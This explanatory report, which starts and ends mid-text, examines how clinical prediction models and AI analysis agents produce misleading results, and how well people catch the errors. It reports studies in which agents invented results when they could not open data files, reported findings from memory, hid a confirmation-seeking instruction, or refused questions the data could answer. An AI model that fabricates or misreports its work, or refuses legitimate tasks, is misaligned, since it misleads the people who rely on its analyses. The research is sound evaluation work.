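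van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Using the model then changes the treatment of only one group. A higher AUC means that the gap between the groups has widened, either because the patients with a good outlook did better or because those with a poor outlook did worse. To know which, a hospital has to know whom it treated before.

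| Treatment before | Treatment with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration is the match between a stated probability and how often the outcome occurs. Checking it would have revealed a change at the cancer centre, since the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 per cent chance of survival and only 20 per cent survived. But good models can fail this check too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Staff respond with fluids and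 hydrocortisone, blood pressure holds up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no difference to patients. A hospital that drops models when their accuracy falls could therefore drop one that was saving lives.

Updating the model with new data can make a harmful prediction worse. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, they die, and their deaths enter the data for the next version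 of the model, which predicts a 0 per cent chance. Even if the technology improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records will not show it. Balcarcel and colleagues propose that developers give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, but they acknowledge that this is only a partial remedy and leaves the model with less data.

Acting on a prediction can also hide its errors without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, the death seems to confirm their prediction, whether or not treatment could have saved the patient.

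The cancer and ECMO cases are hypothetical, so they show that such harm is possible but not how often it occurs. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some of them AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also mention scores for small cell lung cancer meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, but they do not show that these scores have harmed anyone. They argue that the best test is to give a randomly chosen group of caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree but warn that a trial may take years, by which time the model could be out of date.

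A clinic could create a similar loop without any medical decision. If it double-books patients whom the software flags as likely no-shows, those who do come will wait longer. Some will leave before being seen, and the receptionist may record another missed appointment.

### Three kinds of missing context

A worker who knows the missing context may be able to prevent these mistakes. Missing context is a fact that would change the right action but that nobody recorded, that the software did not use, or that has changed since the data were collected.

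Doctors' impressions of their patients often go unrecorded. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function. Caruana and colleagues explain that zero meant either that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Patients without a measurement had a lower risk of dying, which suggests that doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy. The doctors' judgement was useful information, but it appeared in the data only as a zero, and it would not appear at all in data from a hospital that tested everyone.

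Other facts are on file but in a format the software does not read. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compares caseworkers' ratings of families on a standard risk form with their written notes, using 2,000 child protection cases from Washington State. Where the notes described at least moderate risk from an unsafe home, caseworkers had marked "No Risk" on the form in 31.5 per cent of cases. The figure was 27.2 per cent for economic hardship and 22.6 per cent for a lack of basic resources.

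These are not error rates for the form, because the same caseworkers completed both records and the family's situation may have changed between them. A form might also record past abuse while the notes explain that a parent has since made the child safe. But developers have used data from such forms, without the notes, to build newer prediction tools. Adding the notes would not necessarily fix this. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) warns against using such notes for prediction because they contain caseworkers' biases.

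The same 2023 study found that the risks to a family and the things that protect it change over the life of a case. A score from any single moment gives an incomplete picture. If a family was homeless when the software calculated its score and has since found a flat, a caseworker who relies on the score may act on a problem that no longer exists.

A whole model can go out of date in this way. Lasko and colleagues note that models that work well at one hospital often do worse at another, or at the same hospital later. A model may use clues such as which machine took a chest X-ray or whether a laboratory test was done at a weekend. If the hospital moves the machine to another ward, the clue may mean something different. Lasko and colleagues do not consider using such clues cheating, because radiologists also want to know who ordered an image and why. But a radiologist would probably hear that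 the machine had moved.

### When a good prediction is enough

Some decisions need only a prediction. Caruana (2022) argues in the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the pneumonia model is correct as it stands for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare with their usual care, and its estimate does not change that care. Similarly, the clinic manager can use predicted attendance to decide how many nurses should work on Monday, because the rota does not affect how many patients come and she already knows what a nurse can do for them.

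Balcarcel and colleagues similarly say that a model needs an analysis of causes if it influences treatment, but may not if it only estimates risk. An organisation can go from estimating risk to influencing treatment without noticing. For example, if the insurer saw that asthma patients rarely died of pneumonia and stopped paying for their intensive care, its prediction would soon be wrong.

A prediction can also guide an action that does affect the outcome, as long as the people at highest risk benefit most. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which doctors expect to help everyone to some extent and people at high risk of heart disease the most. Ranking patients by risk then also ranks them by benefit. ECMO fits this pattern less well. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage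 heart failure who cannot have a transplant, while another high-risk patient may still benefit.

The clinic's reminder calls meet the condition. In the invented figures, every 100 calls to high-risk patients prevent about ten missed appointments, compared with five for every 100 calls to low-risk patients, so the receptionists are right to call the high-risk patients first. But the manager can know this only by comparing similar patients who did and didn't get calls. If the high-risk patients were missing appointments because they had no transport, the calls might not help them. She would then do better to call the low-risk patients, even though the risk scores were just as accurate.

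## Tests of automated analysts working alone

The problems described so far can arise even when software calculates correctly. Language-model agents also write code, choose a statistical method and draft the conclusion, and they can make mistakes at any of these steps before a worker sees the result.

Suppose the clinic manager asks an agent whether the shuttle reduced missed appointments. The agent might misread a column and count cancelled appointments as missed. It might compare this month with last month, when a comparison with the same month last year would be equally defensible and might give a different answer. The manager will not know this if the report mentions only one comparison. Or the agent might correctly find a fall of 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5 points, and conclude that the shuttle works, which the result does not support.

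### Errors in execution

For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out thousands of complete analyses. In early trials, a faulty set-up stopped some agents from opening the data files, but they still submitted confident reports with invented results. Others, asked to reanalyse the data from a well-known study, reported its published findings from memory.

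In the main experiment, an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults or missing results. Among runs with a neutral prompt, it rejected 5 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29 per cent of those by Qwen3 Coder. Many of the rejected Qwen reports confused one variable with another or broke off before the end. The auditor may have been lenient towards runs by its own model, although two of the researchers reviewed a sample of its verdicts and found no major disagreements.

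Newer models rarely fail in such basic ways. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark from July 2026 that has since been revised, tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each task includes a short story and usually requires the model to analyse a table of data. The researchers generated the data from equations, so they know the correct answers. For some questions, the correct answer is that the data are not enough to tell. Each model took two exams three times, a realistic one with 100 tasks and a harder one with 200.

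| | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed, all models together | 15.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of failures: no usable answer | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of failures: wrong decision, such as answering an unanswerable question | 51.4% | 41.2% |
| Share of failures: inaccurate number or margin of error | 37.8% | 55.3% |

Across both exams, only about 5 per cent of failures were cases in which the agent produced no usable answer. These failures tended not to recur. Of the tasks on which a model failed this way at least once, it did so all three times on only 8 per cent. The equivalent figure was 36 per cent for wrong decisions and 52 per cent for inaccurate numbers, so rerunning an analysis would often repeat those mistakes.

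Decisions have improved too, though not in every family of models. The hard exam included 97 questions that called for a decision, such as whether the data were sufficient to answer the question. The share answered correctly in all three attempts rose from 64 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 87 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 62 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 81 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. But it fell from 73 per cent for Kimi K2.6 to 55 per cent for its successor, Kimi K3.

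### Choices of method that the reader does not see

In their main experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis to test. The datasets came from an earlier study of whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate, but each agent chose how to clean the data, what to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty.

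The test ran four models from 2025 with five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one was sceptical, one was enthusiastic, and two asked the agent to confirm the hypothesis. The more forceful of those two told the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and not to mention this instruction in its report.

Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67 per cent) passed the audit. Even these runs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical prompt and the most forceful one by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 points for the programming trial. Changing the model also shifted the results.

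The agents produced these differences through choices that many analysts would accept. In the football data, for example, the same player appears many times. Agents with the sceptical prompt often allowed for this when calculating standard errors, while those with the most forceful prompt tended to use less cautious methods. A clinic faces the same choice when one patient has ten appointments, because he may miss all ten for the same reason. In the programming trial, the agents under pressure to confirm the hypothesis removed unusual results much more often.

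Few managers would tell an agent to find support by any means necessary. The enthusiastic prompt, which told the agent to expect the data to confirm the hypothesis, is closer to ordinary use, and the two confirmation-seeking prompts were the ones that lowered p-values. Human analysts also disagree. When 29 teams of researchers analysed the football data for a study published in 2018, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. But each agent run took at most an hour, so someone who wants a particular answer can easily order many analyses and keep the one that gives it.

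The answer can also change between attempts when nobody is trying to influence it. In one CausalDS task where the true effect was 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three attempts. Different ways of adjusting for a confounder gave very different answers in this task, and the agents chose a method anew on each attempt. A manager who received only the third report would think the effect was about twice its real size.

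### Errors in labelling text

An agent may have to turn free text into data before analysing it, for example by labelling the patient comments that contain complaints about parking. Researchers call this annotation. Labelling errors can create a false pattern if they are more common in one group than in another.

Suppose two clinics each receive 500 comments, 100 of which complain about parking. A model correctly identifies 90 of those 100 at each clinic. It also wrongly marks some of the other comments as parking complaints: 3 per cent at the first clinic and 10 per cent at the second, where patients often describe their drive. It counts 102 complaints at the first clinic and 130 at the second. The difference is statistically significant by the usual threshold (p is about 0.04), even though parking complaints are equally common at both clinics and 93 per cent of all the labels are correct.

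Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science and collected 13 million labels from 18 language models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels and compared the results with the conclusions that the correct labels support. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying ideology with some models.

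Errors were most common, at close to 70 per cent, for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05. Some of these errors are hard to avoid, because a few wrong labels can move a p-value across the 0.05 threshold, for example from 0.051 to 0.049, and change the conclusion. Better prompts generally did little to prevent errors. Someone who tried several models and prompts and kept the most convenient result could produce a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

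Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 more recent models on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models looked for AI-written text in scientific reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were publicly available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers varied the prompts and settings in 11 ways. In 74 per cent of cases for the reviews and 73 per cent for the diaries, a set-up that produced a false effect with one model did not do so with the next model released.

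A pattern in the clinic's comments could therefore appear or vanish because the vendor updated its model. But the diary figure probably overstates this risk. Thomas and colleagues counted a result of 53 per cent or more as a false effect, and a model guessing at random on their 100 pairs of days would reach that about 31 per cent of the time.

### Conclusions that the results do not support

In CausalDS, 59 per cent of wrong decisions were claims that the data could answer a question when they could not. One task concerns the effect of irrigation on soil erosion among farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. Soil type influences both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. An agent can get around this by comparing farmers who received different subsidies, but the comparison shows the effect only on farms where the subsidy changed whether the farmer irrigated. The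 average effect across all farms remains unknown.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro got this right in all three attempts, while seven of the other models got it wrong every time. In a similar task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the average effect could not be determined from the data without further assumptions, but then made such an assumption and reported a number. Some models also declined to answer questions that could be answered from the data. Such refusals made up 41 per cent of GPT-5.5's wrong decisions.

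Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a much longer project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

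The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors. Before the test, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question on this expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents went wrong in their conclusions. One had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The clinic would make the same mistake if it tried two wordings of a reminder message and decided that reminders don't work.

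AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems while the agents were still working. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they kept the weak experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, though one reviewer complained that the hedging obscured what the agent had done and found.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they read and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, gave similar results. Most questions at a clinic require much less than publishable research, so these scores are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail there. But an agent could easily make the same error, drawing a broad conclusion from a few weak tests, in a report on missed appointments.

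### Confidence compared with accuracy

If an agent is sometimes wrong, a worker needs to know which results to trust. A well-calibrated agent helps with this, because the findings it gives with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be right about 80 per cent of the time. An overconfident agent is right less often than its stated confidence implies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that measuring this takes only two things for each answer, a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. Suppose an organisation collects both for 100 findings:

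| Stated confidence | Findings | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

One common measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by the number of findings in each row. Here it is (50 × 15 + 30 × 20 + 20 × 0) / 100, or 13.5 points. Another, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct finding as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and this agent scores 0.22. An agent that stated 70 per cent confidence in every finding would score 0.21 and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which findings to check.

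Two studies from 2026 show how much the gap depends on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models read values from images of charts and answer simple questions about them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, and give an estimate for each.

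| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Charts | 89.9% | 96.1% | −6.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | Charts | 88.7% | 94.1% | −5.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Charts | 93.6% | 95.1% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Charts | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Unsolved problems | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |

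Most of the models were slightly underconfident about the charts, but the one that tried the unsolved mathematical problems was extremely overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern across a range of tests. Models were overconfident on average, especially on hard questions, but underconfident on easy ones. The result on the unsolved problems may exaggerate the overconfidence, because the model chose which problems to try. Choosing those with the highest confidence estimates tends to select overestimates, as in the winner's curse.

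Better models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models did beat the human tester. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding outputs that score well, may be one reason for the uneven progress. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, cites research from 2025 and 2026 in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

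A model may also state about as much confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found this in five of the six models it tested on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. Their stated confidence depended mostly on which model was answering.

When the result is a number, the agent can express its confidence as a range. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but in CausalDS the models' intervals contained it less often than that on both exams. About three-quarters of the intervals that missed the true value were in roughly the right place but too narrow. The clinic manager could then read that the shuttle prevents between 8 and 12 missed appointments a week when the data support only a range of 2 to 18.

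### An organisation's own data

Test questions usually come with the relevant information and little else. Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, tested agents that had to find the evidence themselves. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with those files mixed in among many others. Accuracy fell for all six, from 83–89 per cent to 68–81 per cent. Some of Sánchez's conclusions depend on how he graded the answers, but *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on cause and effect, also warns that good benchmark scores may not carry over to work where the evidence is spread across long and changing sources.

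Some benchmarks use real data. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) has 174 questions on 139 datasets, taken from published papers and textbooks, and scores the choice of research design separately from the calculation. But researchers had already judged these datasets suitable for a study. Nobody has done that for the clinic's appointment records, where receptionists may have changed how they enter cancellations halfway through the year.

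Even the unanswerable questions in CausalDS are easier than similar questions at work. The agent learns from the story about the farmers that soil type matters and that nobody measured it, so it only has to work out what follows. No one would tell an agent at the clinic that the builders had left the patients' car park open, or that the reminder calls had stopped in March. GPT-6 Astra's good record of declining to answer does not show that it would also decline when nobody had mentioned the missing fact.

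Many workers also use tools that these tests do not cover. Wu, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Insights as Data*, built a display for the pattern finder in Microsoft's Power BI, which ranks patterns by how interesting they are. They evaluated it with interviews and a case study, but did not check whether the patterns were real. In the case study, a basketball fan believed that centres had scored more in the 1960s and 1970s and small forwards more in recent years. The tool showed that players in all five positions had scored about equally in total since 1947, which seemed to contradict him. Both could be true, because different positions could have led in different decades.

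An organisation could put its own questions to an agent and record how often the agent is right. This is easy for a forecast of Monday's attendance, which can be checked on Tuesday, but much harder for a claim that construction caused the missed appointments, because the clinic may never find out whether it did.

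## Experiments on whether people notice a faulty analysis

When software makes one of these mistakes, the organisation depends on whoever receives the result to notice. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them analyses, charts and predictions, some of them faulty, and recording what they do.

### Patterns people find on their own

People also report false patterns when they explore data without automated advice. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) created artificial datasets containing some real relationships, so they knew which patterns were real and which arose by chance. University students explored the data with an interactive charting tool, and over 60 per cent of the findings they recorded were false.

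As in an automated search, the cause is the number of comparisons. A student who picks out the two most striking of 30 charts has made at least 30 comparisons, even if she never runs a statistical test. The 60 per cent figure would differ in data with more or fewer real relationships. Still, having a manager search the dashboard herself is not a safe alternative to using the software. Her agreement with an automated finding also adds little evidence if she is looking at the same chart.

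### Marketing staff looking for mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people in much the same position as the clinic manager. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data in their decisions at least once a month, and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses by Llama 3.1 70B, an older and weaker model than those in the latest tests of automated analysts. The data covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at a fictional television company. Participants saw only a plain-language explanation of the code, and the researchers had checked these explanations for accuracy.

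The study strongly encouraged participants to find mistakes. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Only one noticed many of the flaws, and some that could have led to a bad decision went unnoticed.

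| Question for the model | Flaw in the answer | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| How much would sales rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200? | It tested only $1,000 | Five of ten |
| Why did sales peak on certain dates? | It ignored holidays | A minority |
| What levels of advertising and other factors would maximise sales? | It considered only levels the company had tried before | Nobody |
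| Which new variables would help to predict sales? | It left out useful ones, such as the delayed effect of marketing | Nobody |

Anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales, and it takes no special knowledge to see that $1,000 is not the whole range from $800 to $1,200. Virk and Liu conclude that people had difficulty applying what they already knew to an unfamiliar technical text.

One of the analyses compared two ways of predicting sales and selected the one with a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. The square root of that number, about 11,600, is roughly how far a typical prediction misses. To know whether that is acceptable, a reader would have to compare it with the company's usual sales. The analysis also tested its predictions on only a fifth of the data, little more than five weeks' worth. A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in the method, but a chief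 marketing officer came closer to the problem, complaining that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

Participants could deal with technical material to some extent, since 72 per cent of the flaws they found involved it. They also raised some mistaken objections. For example, one participant wanted more data for testing the model than for building it. Every analysis in the study had at least one flaw, so the results do not show whether these participants would have rejected sound analyses too.

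In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the flaws easier to see. They divided each explanation into labelled steps, and for half the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step, such as another way of measuring error. Eighteen new people took part, nine for each version of a task. Eight of the nine people shown just the labelled steps noticed that the model had tested only one price, compared with four of the nine who were also shown alternatives.

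On four other tasks, however, the participants who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. The alternatives did not point to those flaws directly, so they may simply have encouraged people to think harder. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. The groups were small and the second survey used newly generated answers, so these results are preliminary. Some participants were much better than others at judging the alternatives, but neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference.

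### Beginners making charts with a chatbot

Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, observed people in conditions closer to ordinary work, where they seldom get a warning on every answer or a bonus for finding mistakes. They asked 20 people with no training or professional experience in data analysis or design to use ChatGPT to answer questions about films or cars. Participants were aged 18 to 30, and most were students. Each completed three tasks without a time limit and wrote down three to five findings per task.

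ChatGPT produced 178 charts in the 60 sessions, of which 22 were unusable and 20 were of little use. In 26 sessions, participants received at least one of these charts, recorded a factually incorrect finding, or both. Yet participants tried to verify the data only three times, mainly by asking how ChatGPT had calculated something. Several said in interviews that they did not fully trust ChatGPT, but on average participants rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9.

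Participants tended to respond only when a chart looked wrong, and then often failed to fix it. Of 16 attempts to make a cluttered chart readable, 11 did not work. ChatGPT was no better at noticing problems. It identified none of the 42 poor charts as faulty, although it suggested an optional improvement for 30 of them.

Some problems could not be seen in the chart itself. Two participants asked about film budgets and revenue over time and received line charts of almost identical design, but with opposite trends. One chart showed the average for each year and the other showed the total, and neither participant saw the other's chart. If studios released 10 films in one year with an average budget of $50 million, and 40 films some years later with an average of $30 million, the average would fall by 40 per cent while the total rose from $500 million to $1.2 billion. Both charts would be accurate,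 but a film investor who saw only one might draw the wrong conclusion.

Only 11 of the findings participants wrote down were factually incorrect. With three to five findings in each of 60 sessions, that is about 4 to 6 per cent, far below the 60 per cent in the experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues. But findings in this study, such as that comedies earned more than dramas, were factually correct if they were true of the dataset. Zgraggen and colleagues asked whether a pattern reflected a real relationship or only chance in that particular sample. A manager deciding what to do next month needs to know whether the relationship is real, and checking the finding against the same data does not show that.

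Ten of the 11 incorrect findings came from participants' own reading of charts that were unusable, cluttered or badly designed. None of the 11 were copied from ChatGPT. A tool can therefore mislead a worker even when its written explanation contains no error.

### Whether specialists do better

Trained analysts may adopt the software's choices even though they know which questions to ask. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, all had experience working out causes from data. They had to evaluate an advisory programme for farms in an imaginary cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

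The task required four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. For each analyst and each choice, the researchers randomly picked which option the agent would favour. The agent then argued for that option without distorting the data, and had instructions to change its position if the evidence went against it. Nobody told the analysts this.

On average, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) describes the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, gives the figure for each choice.

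| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time compared between groups | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

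A coin flip decided what each agent favoured, so the figures would have been about 50 per cent if the agents had no influence. An average of 86 per cent means that an option was roughly 72 percentage points (86 minus 14) more popular when the agent argued for it than against it.

This measures influence rather than error, because both options were reasonable. *Studio Anthropic*, TecnoAndroid's Italian report on the trial, notes in the analysts' defence that an analyst with no strong view could sensibly accept a good argument for either. But many analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them.

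The analysts also seem to have underestimated the agent's influence. In their written explanations, 77 per cent used at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent said where it came from. Of those who answered a final survey, 52 per cent thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more of the credit. Asking staff how much they relied on a tool may therefore reveal little about how much it affected them.

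The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the opposite. For the overall effect, TecnoAndroid reports p-values of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between participants. Both values are one-sided, meaning they test for an effect in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, leaving both above 0.05. By this stage the analysts could compare a calculated result with a target productivity increase of 3 to 4 per cent, but the agent may already have affected that result through the earlier choices of method.

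Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. The agent may not explain these differences, because the analysts chose their own group and those who worked alone had less experience on average. The trial also covered only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had strengthened the agents' preferences to make any effect easier to measure, so the influence may be weaker in ordinary work.

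An organisation that wants an independent check should still consider whether its specialist uses the agent that produced the analysis. An analyst who reviews the clinic's parking finding with that agent's help may choose the same measure and comparison clinics for the same reasons.

Specialists can also check an agent's work against evidence outside the agent. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists who study where cells lie in tissue as they used Claude Science, a research agent, on their own data. All ten looked at images to judge its work, and four opened the data or results in a separate viewer that they already knew. One scientist, who could not tell what the agent was still doing after it had returned an image, looked through its files and logs, then used the viewer to confirm that the agent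 had removed the background correctly.

These scientists knew what their tissue should look like and had the original images, while the beginners with ChatGPT lacked this knowledge and had no second source. Checking was still difficult. Eight of the ten scientists had trouble following what the agent was doing, and one needed 24 minutes to get a working view of the data after a first attempt failed. The study describes how the scientists checked but does not measure how many errors they missed.

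Skill may not protect people from poor advice in every task. A commentary in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. The group is small, but the result suggests that software that helps an average reader can make an expert perform worse.

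### Predictions about patients

An alert or risk score gives the worker less to inspect than a written analysis does. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely in a simulation. In each of ten cases, participants rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading towards an emergency and low ratings to the others.

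Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the condition, they also saw the software's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both, or neither. More accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent. These percentages are changes in a score based on the concern ratings, not the share of nurses who made a wrong decision.

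Suppose every prediction either raised performance by 55 per cent, like the good ones, or lowered it by 100 per cent, like the worst ones, from the same starting score. By a rough calculation, the tool would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 35 per cent of its predictions were bad. Many tools would meet that standard. But the average counts an unnecessary visit to a stable patient the same as a missed emergency, which a hospital would consider worse.

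The students and nurses had enough evidence to question a wrong prediction. The patient's data were on the screen, and in some cases the software's notes did not support its prediction. Following the prediction anyway is what Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias, which is weak or strong depending on whether the nurse looked at the other data. Most participants were students, so experienced nurses may respond differently.

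In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests work reliably only with enough tumour DNA. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images again at least two weeks later with an estimate from an AI model. The researchers used a real model so that its mistakes would be realistic, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024).

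The AI improved the estimates overall, but Rosbach and colleagues found an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, counting cases in which an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Earlier medical studies found that people gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

Partial reliance can cause these reversals too. Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

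weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. In a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI, the average was 54 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model suggests that the AI's estimate influenced the pathology experts almost as much as their own first estimate did.

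Suppose the true percentage of tumour cells is 50 in each of two images, and the expert always moves their estimate halfway towards the AI's. Hugie and colleagues report that the pathology team counted an estimate as correct if it was within five percentage points of the reference value.

| First estimate | AI estimate | Final estimate | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (wrong) | 56 | 43 (still wrong) | From 20 points to 7 |
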